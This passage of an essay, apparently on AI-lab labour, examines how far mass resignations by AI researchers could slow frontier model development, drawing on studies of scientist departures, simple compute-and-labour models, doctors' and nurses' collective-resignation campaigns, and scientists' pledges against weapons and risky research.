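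Resignations also slow down the colleagues who stay. They can no longer ask the person who knew why the data pipeline works as it does, and they have to spend time training the replacement. If ten people leave a team of 30, the other 20 may get little research done for months. AI coding tools could reduce this disruption, because new staff can search the tools' records of what people asked for and what happened.

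### Dismissals, bombs and deaths

Ordinary resignations are a poor guide to how much a company loses when researchers leave, because people often leave groups that are already in trouble. Economists have therefore looked for departures that had nothing to do with how well the group was doing.

From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and some political opponents from German universities. Some science departments lost nobody, and others lost more than half their staff. Allied bombing later destroyed some departments' buildings and spared others. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used both shocks to compare the value of scientists with the value of facilities. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its facilities lowered it by 0.05. If output follows a bell curve, the first loss would move an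 average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the second would move it to the 48th. The dismissals were still lowering output after the effect of the bombing had disappeared.

Losing star scientists hurt far more, which Waldinger attributed to how much they helped attract other good scientists. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2009), which covered every physicist, chemist and mathematician at German universities from 1925 to 1938, he found that scientists became less productive when they lost co-authors, but not when they lost colleagues in their own department.

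*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010) studied 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% on average and stayed down. For a star with 50 collaborators, that would be like losing another 2.5 to 4 researchers. Output fell mainly among collaborators who worked on ideas similar to the star's, wherever they were based.

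Both sets of results suggest that a departure most harms the people working on the same problem as the researcher who left. In a university department that may be two or three people, but at an AI company hundreds may be working on one model, so the harm could spread further.

There are also reasons to expect less harm. A chemist in the 1930s needed far less equipment than an AI researcher does, so facilities probably matter more now than in Waldinger's data. German universities also had trouble replacing the people they dismissed, many of whom were among the best in the world, while OpenAI can advertise worldwide. On the other hand, a resignation, unlike a death, may give colleagues a reason to leave. Axios noted that one major departure from an AI lab can set off others.

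### Researchers and computing power

An AI company can also respond to resignations by using more chips. A simple way to model this is to let L stand for the amount of research labour and K for the amount of computing power, each measured as a fraction of what the company has now, and to suppose that

speed of progress = L^0.4 × K^0.6

If 30% of the researchers leave and they are no better or worse than average, L falls to 0.7. Since 0.7^0.4 is 0.87, progress slows by about 13%, and the company needs 60 weeks to do what used to take a year. If 90% leave, progress slows by about 60%, and a year's work takes two and a half years.

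A 13% slowdown is small compared with the gaps between companies. A company with a four-month lead would stay ahead for about two and a half years if its rivals kept their old speed. With a 60% slowdown, it would stay ahead for less than seven months.

The company could also make up for the lost researchers by buying more computing power. After losing 30% of its researchers, it would need 27% more computing power to return to its old speed. If it doubled its computing power every year, it would add that much in about four months. After losing 90%, it would need 4.6 times its original computing power.

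The exponent of 0.4 is an assumption. In this kind of model, a company that spends its research budget efficiently will spend a share on staff equal to the exponent, so outsiders could estimate it from company accounts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes on capital such as chips. If staff accounted for a fifth of the budget, the exponent would be 0.2, and losing 30% of staff would slow progress by 7%.

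The formula also assumes that chips can replace researchers fairly well. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, chips and researchers are only useful in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. Higher values mean that one can replace the other more easily. In the formula above, σ is 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made the first estimate of σ for frontier AI research. In its baseline model, chips and researchers were strong substitutes, but σ was close to 0 in a second model that accounted for experiments having to grow with frontier AI models. The paper warns that its data on research computing and wages are limited, so it can't settle which model is right.

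The table below uses the standard formula for other values of σ, keeping the weights at 0.4 and 0.6:

speed = (0.4 × L^r + 0.6 × K^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

| How well chips replace researchers | Slowdown if 30% leave | Slowdown if 90% leave |
|---|---|---|
| Well (σ = 2) | 13% | 47% |
| Fairly well (σ = 1) | 13% | 60% |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 15% | 78% |
| Not at all (σ = 0), with just enough researchers for the chips | 30% | 90% |
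| Not at all (σ = 0), with half as many researchers again as the chips can keep busy | 0% | 85% |

Unless σ is very low, its value makes little difference to how much a company loses if 30% of its researchers walk out. It matters much more if nearly all of them leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

When σ is 0, the result depends on what the company is short of. If it is short of researchers, extra chips can't make up for the people who left. If researchers are already queuing for chips, a third of them could leave without slowing anything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several possible bottlenecks in AI research besides a shortage of people, including data and the computing power for experiments and training. Researchers planning a walkout can roughly estimate their leverage from how long they wait for chips.

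### When the best people leave

If the researchers with the best outside offers are the ones who resign, the company loses more than it would by losing average researchers. As an illustrative guess, suppose that 5% of the research staff do half of the useful work. If they leave, L falls to 0.5 and progress slows by 24%, whereas losing a random 5% would slow it by only 2%.

If everyone who stays also becomes 5% to 8% less productive, as the collaborators of Azoulay's stars did, the slowdown grows to about 26%. If the company also wastes a tenth of its computing power on badly chosen experiments, the slowdown reaches about 31%. On these numbers, losing 5% of the staff could do more than twice as much damage as losing a random 30%.

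Famous researchers may matter less to a company than its lesser-known staff. FutureSearch's *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era* (2026) cites an analysis by Mike Frantzen of 157 frontier model releases and 171 personnel moves. Frantzen concluded that a lab's lasting advantage lies in its training software and in hundreds of mid-career people whom the press never mentions. Waldinger's stars mattered largely because they attracted other people, and the damage from losing that attraction takes years to build up. A company that lost the engineers who keep its training runs going would notice within days.

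### What automation does to staff leverage

Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by June 2026. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduced in full, says the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". If they are, researchers may soon have less bargaining power, as some of them expect.

Google gave a more cautious account in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It said that AI was automating some parts of the work but that humans remained involved. The news site Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

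A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over DeepMind in August, sounded bolder. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's summary of an interview, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may have become more useful in those weeks, or the two accounts may differ because they serve different purposes. A safety report that found a large acceleration would put pressure on Google to take more precautions, while an executive has reason to sound ahead of competitors in an interview.

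The 88% figure also doesn't measure how much of the work people do, because it counts a change the same way whether an engineer spent a week on it or typed one sentence of instructions. If one engineer can steer 50 changes a day, the company may need far fewer engineers even though a human is involved in nearly every change. Tracking how researchers spend their time, as Chan and colleagues propose, would better show how many of them a company could do without.

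A model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) helps explain why automation could either increase or reduce how much a company loses when researchers leave. In the model, research is a set of tasks that must all be done, some of them only by people. AI can improve by getting more done per chip on the tasks it already handles, or by taking over tasks that used to need people.

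For a simple version, suppose that the times taken by the tasks add up, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5 between them. AI handles a share a of the tasks and people handle the rest, h. With an AI capacity of C and a staff of L, spread evenly over their own tasks, the time needed for a given amount of progress is

a²/C + h²/L

At the start, AI and people each handle half of the tasks, and C and L are both 1. The time is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If 30% of the staff leave, L falls to 0.7 and the time rises to 0.25 + 0.25/0.7 = 0.607, so progress slows by 18%. In the table, L = 1 stands for 1,000 researchers.

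| Situation | Tasks only people can do | AI capacity | Researchers | Slowdown if 30% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 1 | 1,000 | 18% |
| AI gets faster at its own tasks | 50% | 10 | 1,000 | 28% |
| AI also takes over more tasks | 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 4% |
| The company then cuts its research staff | 10% | 10 | 100 | 19% |

When AI gets faster without learning to do anything new, the work left to people becomes the bottleneck, and researchers can do more damage by leaving. When AI takes over most of their tasks, a company that keeps all 1,000 researchers has more than it needs, so it can more easily withstand resignations. But if the company cuts its research staff to 100, 30 people can do as much damage by leaving as 300 could before AI took over those tasks, and 30 are much easier to organise.

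According to Axios, AI companies place extraordinary value on a tiny number of people who know how to direct research, even as they race to automate it. High pay is imperfect evidence of this, since a company may also pay to keep someone away from a rival. If AI learns to direct research too, even those few people will lose their leverage.

Nobody can say with confidence when that will happen. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET on a workshop of experts, found no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to speed up or level off as AI does more of the research. The experts' assumptions about how the research works differed so much that new data might not settle the matter.

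Resignations could speed up automation. A company short of engineers could let AI make more changes without human approval, and it would have fewer people to check the results. People who resigned because they thought the company was careless might therefore make it more careless. They could reduce this risk by demanding, before leaving, that the company keep human approval for changes to its training and monitoring systems.

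### Releases after large departures

OpenAI and xAI both kept releasing models after losing many researchers. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows* lists 14 moves from OpenAI to Meta since January 2025, more than on any other route. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, five weeks after Zuckerberg named his first recruits. The forum post *Plotting AI model release cadence* counted major releases from 2023 to mid-2026 and ranked OpenAI second with 11, behind Anthropic with 13 and ahead of Google with 8.

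xAI lost a larger part of its team. Wayt, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on its Grok models had left since SpaceX bought the company in February 2026. All of the co-founders except Elon Musk had gone too. Yet xAI published the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* in April, and Grok 4.5 was out by early August. Eight months had passed between the model cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, with smaller updates in between, so xAI does not seem to have slowed down.

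Release dates are too crude a measure to show most losses. Suppose OpenAI had 2,000 researchers and each of the 14 who went to Meta did the work of ten. Losing them would reduce research labour by 7% and slow progress by about 3%, or ten days a year. A company can easily move a launch by ten days for marketing reasons. It can also release a weaker model on time, or give a small update a big version number.

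The companies were also hiring and adding chips throughout, so their releases might have come faster still if nobody had left. At xAI, some of the 50 had been laid off or fired, and managers presumably chose people they thought they could spare. The forum post on release pace similarly notes that releases might speed up because AI is doing the research, but also because of more money, better management or a decision to ship more often.

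Comparing companies is no easier. In Frantzen's data, labs that lost more senior people went on to build better models than similar labs, because other companies recruit from the most successful labs. The pattern doesn't mean that losing senior staff improves a lab's models.

When Jeff Dean and three colleagues left DeepMind on 5 August 2026, forecasters wrote down what they expected to happen. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) put the odds that Google would reach the frontier again at zero. FutureSearch thought people were exaggerating the harm from the departures, but still didn't expect Gemini 4 to be generally available until June 2027. Kavukcuoglu announced the first version, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, and it became generally available two weeks later. On 28 October another version, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on Artificial Analysis's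 index of AI models, although Google had restricted access to the model.

The forecasters were badly wrong about Google, but their error is weaker evidence about the effect of the departures than it might seem. Kan and colleagues blamed Google's slow, timid culture, and its decision to sell chips to Anthropic, more than the loss of any one person. FutureSearch based its date mainly on how long large models take to train and how often Google had missed its own dates. DeepMind had also not been thriving while Dean was there. In July Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) cited half a dozen current and former employees who said that poor morale was contributing to delays, so staff can evidently slow a company down without leaving it.

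Gemini 4 was also partly the work of the people who left. Google began the model's main training run in late July, about a week before they left, so they were there while their colleagues were designing it. If their absence hurts Google, the harm is more likely to appear in the next generation of models. That delay weakens a threat to quit, because a manager worried about this year's launch may be willing to lose people the company won't miss until next year.

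## Mass resignations by doctors and nurses

A hospital that loses its anaesthetists has to cancel operations the same day, whereas losing a few researchers may not affect an AI company until its next model. Doctors and nurses in several countries have used this leverage to bargain with governments. Of eight large campaigns between 2007 and 2025, at least seven won part of what they demanded, and five of those ended before anyone had left. These campaigns all made international news, though, and others may have failed unnoticed.

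Organisers usually collect resignation letters that take effect on one date, weeks or months ahead, and bargain until then. In 2011 Hungarian trainee doctors deposited theirs with a lawyer, according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life. The letters were to take effect at the end of the year unless the government raised their pay. Israeli trainee doctors also left theirs with a third party that year. Like a conditional pledge, leaving letters with a third party lets people commit without going first, and managers may not learn who has signed until the organisers deliver the letters.

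A shared date also stops hospitals from replacing people one at a time. Israel National News reported that the president of Israel's National Labor Court asked the trainees there to leave gradually so that hospitals could absorb the losses, but they refused.

Few of the people who sign these letters want to leave their jobs. In *Shop Floor Power*, Granberg (2017) described collective resignations by Swedish nurses as a kind of brinkmanship, in which nurses vow to resign but generally don't intend to. Granberg argued that the nurses' power stays latent until they threaten to resign together.

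### Deals before the deadline

In the autumn of 2007 the Finnish nurses' union, Tehy, demanded a 24% pay rise, more than twice what other unions had accepted. About 13,000 nurses said they were ready to resign in November. Eurofound's *Nurses' union rejects pay offer and calls for industrial action* (2007) reports that they were about 40% of the union's members in the hospitals involved. The union chose wards where patients would suffer soonest, including intensive care, maternity and emergency care, according to Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health (2007).

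People who resign have less protection than strikers. Those who resigned therefore told nurses not to apply for the vacant posts, and insisted that nobody would go back until the hospitals took everybody back.

The local authorities that employed the nurses had offered a rise of €30 a month, according to The Irish Times' *Finnish nurses threaten all-out strike*, and the prime minister refused to add any money. On 16 November parliament passed a law that let officials order nurses to work even after they had resigned. Two days later the two sides agreed on rises of €350 to €650 a month. EPSU's *Nurses' mass resignations avoided as union signs deal* puts the rises at 22–28% by the union's own figures, but over four years instead of the two and a half that nurses had wanted.

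In 2010 the Czech hospital doctors' union launched a campaign called "Thank you, we're leaving" and demanded pay of 1.5 to 3 times the existing level. By the new year 3,837 doctors, about a quarter of those in the country's hospitals, had given notice that they would leave on 1 March 2011. In one region 80% had given notice, according to the BBC's *Czech doctors go for broke*. The doctors settled less than two weeks before the deadline.

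The health minister, Leoš Heger, said the campaign verged on blackmail. His ministry doubted that so many doctors could find work abroad, because most lacked the languages and qualifications. The union replied that most of them didn't want to emigrate and could easily work in private clinics. Radio Prague International's *Government determined to ride out the storm in the health sector* reported that some officials said the resignations would help them reorganise the hospitals.

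In February the union accepted a say in health reforms and 2 billion crowns (about €80 million) for salaries, according to Aktualne.cz's *Czech health care crisis over, doctors promised EUR80mil* (2011). If hospitals had spent all of the money in one year on some 16,500 doctors, each would have got about 10,000 crowns a month, which is within the 8,000 to 12,000 the union was by then asking for. But Heger had refused to promise that only doctors would get the money, and nurses were angry when the union's chair said they would have to wait because they hadn't joined in.

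### Three Slovak campaigns

Some doctors in Slovakia carried out their threat to leave. In September 2011, 2,411 of the 7,500 doctors at state-run hospitals gave notice that they would leave on 1 December, and about 400 later withdrew it, according to The Slovak Spectator (2011). They wanted the government to raise their pay by €700 a month and drop a plan to turn hospitals into joint-stock companies. The government offered €300. Days before the deadline, it declared a state of emergency at 15 hospitals, under which doctors who stayed away risked fines or prison.

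About 1,200 left anyway, half of those who had originally given notice. *Slovakian doctors promise further action to secure affordable healthcare*, a *BMJ* report, put the number at 1,600, or two-thirds, including seven in ten surgeons and anaesthetists. When the government called them back to work, their union advised them to see their own doctors and get signed off with stress, according to Global Voices (2012). The government brought in 25 Czech army doctors. On 3 December it agreed to raise pay in three stages, and later that month parliament halted the hospital plan. Most of the public had not supported the doctors.

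The Slovak walkout also helped doctors in Hungary, whose resignations were due to take effect a month later. Their organisers had collected nearly 3,000 letters, and at the end of December the government made an offer that led to pay rises in 2012. *Serving the Public, Fighting Against the State* (Szabó, 2016) questions how many of the Hungarian doctors would really have left, and argues that the news from Slovakia did as much to change the government's mind as anything in Hungary.

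Slovak doctors used the same method twice more. In 2022 more than 2,000 of them, about a quarter of hospital doctors, gave notice effective 1 December, and the government settled on 26 November. Average pay including bonuses was to rise by 31% the next year, from €3,493 a month to €4,574, according to Radio Slovakia International's *Doctors' strike over, MPs' turn now*.

In 2024 a new government cut back the later rises in that agreement, and more than 3,300 doctors gave notice for 1 January. Parliament responded by passing a law, by 74 votes to 70, that let the government declare an emergency of up to 120 days and refuse to accept resignations. Doctors who stayed away from work could go to prison. The government still agreed on 20 December to restore the rises, according to The Star's *Slovak gov't agrees with medical trade union over salary rise* (2024). The doctors kept their notices in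 place until New Year's Eve because about 20 colleagues at private hospital chains had not yet received the contracts they were due, according to TASR's *LOZ*.

Of these campaigns, this one is most like a threat to protect a pause. The doctors were enforcing a written promise with set amounts and dates, so they didn't have to persuade anyone that the government had broken it.

### Court orders in Israel and a long walkout in South Korea

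Israel's trainee doctors objected to a pay deal that the Israel Medical Association had signed with the Finance Ministry. In September 2011 the National Labor Court ordered more than 1,000 of them to keep working, because it considered their resignation letters a form of collective pressure. "A person who wants to quit, resigns; he does not make conditions," one judge said, according to Globes. The court still allowed them to send personal resignation letters, as long as no organisation was involved and the letters set no conditions for coming back.

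Many did so, and in October about 470 stayed away from work. Hospitals across the country cancelled non-urgent surgery within days. The court ruled that these resignations were organised too, and annulled them. Some trainees said they would defy the order, but the Health Ministry said most went back. Talks with the Finance Ministry continued. Under rules like these, the coordination and conditions that make a joint resignation useful for bargaining also make it illegal.

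South Korea's trainee doctors had far more support but took much longer to win. In February 2024 the government decided to raise annual medical school admissions by 2,000, from 3,058, to ease a shortage of doctors. More than 90% of trainee doctors resigned. They made up less than a tenth of the country's doctors but nearly 40% of those in university hospitals, according to *Korea's 2024 reduction in medical research output amid physician residents' resignation* (Yoo, Choi and colleagues, 2025).

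The South Korean government ordered the doctors back to work, told hospitals not to accept their resignations and threatened to suspend their licences. In *Why I decide to leave South Korea healthcare system* (Moon and Lee, 2024), a neurosurgery trainee wrote that his licence could not be attached to two institutions at once, which would have made it hard to work elsewhere until his hospital accepted his resignation. The government dropped the threat to licences in July. In December President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and one clause of the decree gave doctors 48 hours to return to work, but parliament rejected martial law the next day.

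In March 2025 ministers offered to go back to 3,058 students if the trainees returned, and in April they restored that number for 2026 anyway. Many trainees still stayed out until September, 18 months after the walkout began, The Japan Times (2025) reported. How much the walkout contributed to this victory is unclear, because Yoon, whose plan it was, had lost power in the meantime. The government put up with more than a year of cancelled operations before it gave way, so a large walkout by AI staff may not bring a quick settlement.

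### How AI researchers differ

Most of these doctors and nurses had one main employer, since the state ran or paid for the hospitals. If a Czech doctor moved to Germany, Czech patients lost out, but no rival hospital overtook the one the doctor had left. Swedish nurses in the late 1990s were more like AI researchers. Eurofound's *Nurses resign to seek better pay and conditions* (1999) reports that unemployment among them was almost zero and that they could find another nursing job very quickly. A nurse who wanted better pay could take one of those jobs, but a researcher who wants a pause may defeat the purpose by joining another AI company.

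Health workers also mostly asked for money, which governments could find once they were frightened enough. The two sides could compromise on the size of a raise or spread it over several years, as Finland did. A pause is harder to compromise on, though managers could offer a shorter one or a smaller training run. The Korean trainees, who wanted the government to drop a plan it was committed to, are a better guide to how hard managers might resist. However, they were protecting their own profession from competition, and one newspaper headline called the outcome a defeat by doctors' self-interest. Researchers who demanded a pause would be risking their own pay, so the public might trust their motives more.

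The work of a hospital stops when its staff leave. *Professionals on the road to contention* (Szabó, 2020) points out that care cannot be stored or transported, and substitutes take time to arrange. A trained AI model, however, can go on answering customers for months after the researchers who built it have left. Finnish nurses focused their resignation campaign on intensive care, where work would stop without them. For the same reason, organisers at an AI company would want to recruit the engineers who keep its training runs going, though those engineers may not be the ones most worried about safety.

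Researchers are better placed than doctors in another way. Every day of a doctors' walkout harmed the patients they were trying to help. If researchers walk out to get a pause, the disruption is part of what they want, at least until rivals take over the work. They can therefore hold out with less guilt, and their managers can't shame them over harm to patients.

Governments would also have less excuse to intervene if AI researchers resigned than when doctors and nurses do. Finland and Slovakia justified their emergency laws by the danger to patients, and it would be hard to argue that lives depend on finishing a training run. American courts don't generally order people to keep working for an employer they want to leave. A government that considered AI vital to national security might still look for a way to make researchers stay, and a court could judge the organisers more harshly than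 the people who resign.

AI researchers could easily copy the shared resignation date. Staff could leave signed letters with a lawyer, who would deliver them on 1 March unless the company had switched off a named training run. British notice periods would leave time for bargaining. Staff in California can quit without notice, but the company can cut off their access as soon as it learns of the plan. Hospitals could rarely do this because they needed the staff until the last day. A company that could manage without the signers might prefer to lose them early, much as some Czech officials hoped to use the resignations to reorganise.

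Organisers should also expect some signers to drop out. If only half would leave, as the lower Slovak figure suggests, 200 letters would lead to about 100 departures. AI researchers might drop out less often because they have more savings, or more often because they have more money to lose. Slovakia's doctors also faced prison, which researchers probably wouldn't. The doctors still won, partly because so many of those who left were surgeons and anaesthetists, without whom hospitals can't operate.

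AI staff would also benefit from copying the rule that everyone returns together. Without it, managers could settle the dispute and rehire the people they needed but not the organisers. After the 2011 deal, the Slovak union kept its members out for days until it could arrange a coordinated return. The union still existed in 2024, so it could collect resignation letters again when the government broke its word. Researchers who organised over one training run and then disbanded would have to start from nothing if managers restarted the run a year later.

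## Scientists' pledges to refuse work on weapons and dangerous research

Scientists who refuse to work on weapons want the work itself to stop, as do AI researchers who want a pause, whereas the doctors and nurses who resigned wanted to return to the same work on better terms. The scientists and AI researchers also face the same problem, because someone else can usually do the work instead.

### The Göttingen declaration

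In 1957 the West German government wanted tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons for its new army. Otto Hahn, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and other physicists who advised the government on atomic energy first tried to stop the plan privately, according to the University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”*. On 12 April, 18 physicists published the *Göttingen Declaration* (1957), which explained that tactical bombs were as destructive as ordinary atomic bombs. They said that none of them would help make, test or use nuclear weapons, but promised to keep working on peaceful atomic energy.

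The signers gave up no work by refusing, because the West German government did not need Hahn, Werner Heisenberg or the others to build a bomb. It had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, and the United States was going to supply the warheads.

Refusing may even have helped their field. In a dissertation on the eighteen, Lorenz concluded that they had different motives for acting together, and discussed the declaration partly as public relations for nuclear physics. Some signers had worked on uranium under the Nazis, and people who hoped to build reactors had good reason to make clear that they would not build bombs.

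The declaration did not change the government's plans. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's party won an outright majority that September, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army for nuclear weapons, though the warheads would stay under American control. But the declaration, whose signers included four Nobel laureates, helped start a large protest movement in 1958. West Germany never built a nuclear bomb, but it had already agreed not to before the declaration.

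### The boycott of "Star Wars" money

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars, was a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles. In spring 1985, its managers began recruiting university scientists. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with petitions that later merged into one. According to the text published by the American Physical Society, signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to do the same. They argued that anyone who took the money would lend their university's name to a dubious programme that was seeking support in Congress.

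By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'* reported that the signers made up nearly 60% of the combined faculties of 20 top physics departments.

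Scientists at government and industrial laboratories wrote a separate letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. It had more than 1,600 signatures when they sent it, many from people working on SDI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun*. The signers didn't promise to refuse the work. As Physics Today explained, laboratory staff had little control over where their funding came from, so for some a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign.

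Staff at AI companies are in the same position as the laboratory scientists. A professor who turned down SDI money still had a job and could apply for other grants, but an engineer at OpenAI who turned down the company's money would have to quit.

Some professors probably lost by signing. Two Princeton physicists said that other research money was getting tight and that refusing SDI grants would probably hurt people, according to The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985). Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that he didn't want to fund people who spoke out against the department's aims. But many signers would never have applied for SDI grants. Steven Weinberg, for example, was a particle theorist and was unlikely to design lasers to shoot down missiles.

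Other academics still sought SDI funding, and by August 1985 they had sent the SDI office close to 2,000 applications, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges* reported. An SDI official told the paper that nobody got excited about two or three universities that disliked the programme. For illustration, if the office had money for 500 projects, it could have funded that many even if three-quarters of the applicants had joined the boycott, though the projects might have been weaker. Even at Cornell, where one of the petitions began, the head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts, according to Physics Today.

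Universities were also a small part of the programme. Planners expected them to receive several hundred million dollars from SDI over five years, out of about $24 billion the administration meant to request. Companies and weapons laboratories did most of the work, and hardly anyone there could sign the pledge.

John Kogut, who helped start the Illinois petition, hoped that slowing the programme's growth would give Congress time to reconsider it. Budget figures in Physics Today's *SDI* show that Congress did become less generous.

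| Fiscal year | Requested | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion | 81% |
| 1986 | $4.0 billion | $3.1 billion | 78% |
| 1987 | $5.4 billion | $3.5 billion | 65% |

Funding still more than doubled in two years. The administration asked for $5.9 billion for 1988, according to *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Hildreth, 1987), but Congress let spending level off. In 1993 the Clinton administration ended the programme in its original form.

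How much the boycott contributed to this is unclear. Congress had cut the 1985 request before anyone signed a pledge, and it had other reasons to cut later ones. The government was trying to reduce its deficit, and a panel of computer experts had concluded that nobody could write software reliable enough to run the system. In May 1986, 49 senators complained that the programme was rushing towards a premature decision. The scientists may have encouraged them by contradicting administration officials, who had implied that experts supported SDI almost unanimously. If the boycott slowed SDI, it probably did so by influencing Congress, because the programme never ran short of people.

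The boycott also asked for more than most physicists wanted. A random survey of 549 physicists for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, found that 62% were against deploying the system, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it. An organiser at an AI company could likewise find colleagues who dread what a more capable model would do but still want to carry on with the research.

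### Autonomous weapons and KAIST

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. Its signers agreed that nobody should ever let a machine decide to take a human life, according to the text in the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018). They also promised never to help develop such weapons, according to Meyer's *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* (2018). About 2,400 people and 160 organisations signed at the start.

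Few of the scientists who signed had been designing weapons, so most were promising not to start. Arms makers hired other engineers, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have since used drones that can home in on a target without a pilot's help.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio expected the pledge to work by shaming weapons makers. According to Common Dreams (2018), he pointed out that American companies had stopped making landmines even though the United States never signed the treaty banning them. But most other countries did sign it, which made landmines harder to sell as well as shameful. In 2018 there was no treaty on autonomous weapons, and only 26 countries at the UN talks supported some kind of ban.

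Researchers can contribute to weapons without meaning to, for example by publishing a method for recognising objects in video. Lucy Suchman, a professor at Lancaster University, suggested that developers also commit to tracking how others use their technology and speaking out against misuse.

A smaller protest that April got an answer within hours. Fortune (2018) reported that KAIST, a leading South Korean university, had opened an AI research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and that local news said the centre would work on AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. More than 50 AI researchers from 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research projects until KAIST's president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

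The president gave that assurance almost immediately. Toby Walsh, the Australian professor who organised the boycott, said at first that the assurance left some questions unanswered, according to Crowder (2018). Conn (2018) reported in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* that the researchers called off the boycott on 9 April.

This was a boycott in Hirschman's sense, because the researchers said what would bring them back. They asked one person for one promise that required little of KAIST, and they threatened to withhold contact with foreign colleagues, which a university badly wants and can't buy elsewhere. But they may not have stopped anything. KAIST vehemently denied ever meaning to build such weapons, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*. If that was true, the boycott only got KAIST to say so in public.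 If it wasn't, the researchers couldn't inspect the centre, and Hanwha could take the work elsewhere.

### Two moratoria in biology

Biologists have had more success persuading their colleagues to hold off on a line of research. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some of these experiments would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and others would have put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Berg's group feared that such bacteria might escape and make people ill.

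These scientists gave something up. Berg had already shelved his plan to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Other laboratories could have published first, but none is known to have done so. The moratorium lasted seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the researchers it funded.

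The current case is mirror life. Proteins and DNA can each exist in two mirror-image forms, but all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. In December 2024 scientists published a 299-page report that asked researchers to pause work on creating mirror life and funders to stop supporting it, according to the immunologists' association AAI (2025). Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who co-wrote the report, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that work.

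Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Some of the scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of nobody who still had a long-term goal of creating mirror life.

But this restraint hasn't yet faced a serious test. The scientists who raised the alarm in 2024 thought mirror life was at least a decade away and would need large investments, according to GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering. Researchers can still make mirror-image proteins, which may be useful as drugs because they last longer in the body. Being able to continue this work makes the pause easier to accept, but the work also brings a mirror cell closer. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to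 make one was growing, BBC Science Focus reported.

Official rules have been slow to follow. Britain's main research funder has added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said in The Biologist's article *Danger in the mirror* that he was disappointed that there had been no immediate moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) has proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders.

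### Why the moratoria held

In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments that worried Berg, and the people who ran them mostly knew one another. Most of them depended on public grants and journals, and a biologist who broke the moratorium would have risked losing access to both. They were also delaying the work by only months, and a conference was already planned to decide what came next.

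Recombinant DNA research also offered no large commercial prize yet when scientists kept to a voluntary moratorium in 1974. Genentech, the first big company to use the technology, was founded in 1976. By 1977, several teams were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which promised a fortune, and even a binding rule was barely enough. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified as safe, then destroyed the results and started again with an approved one.

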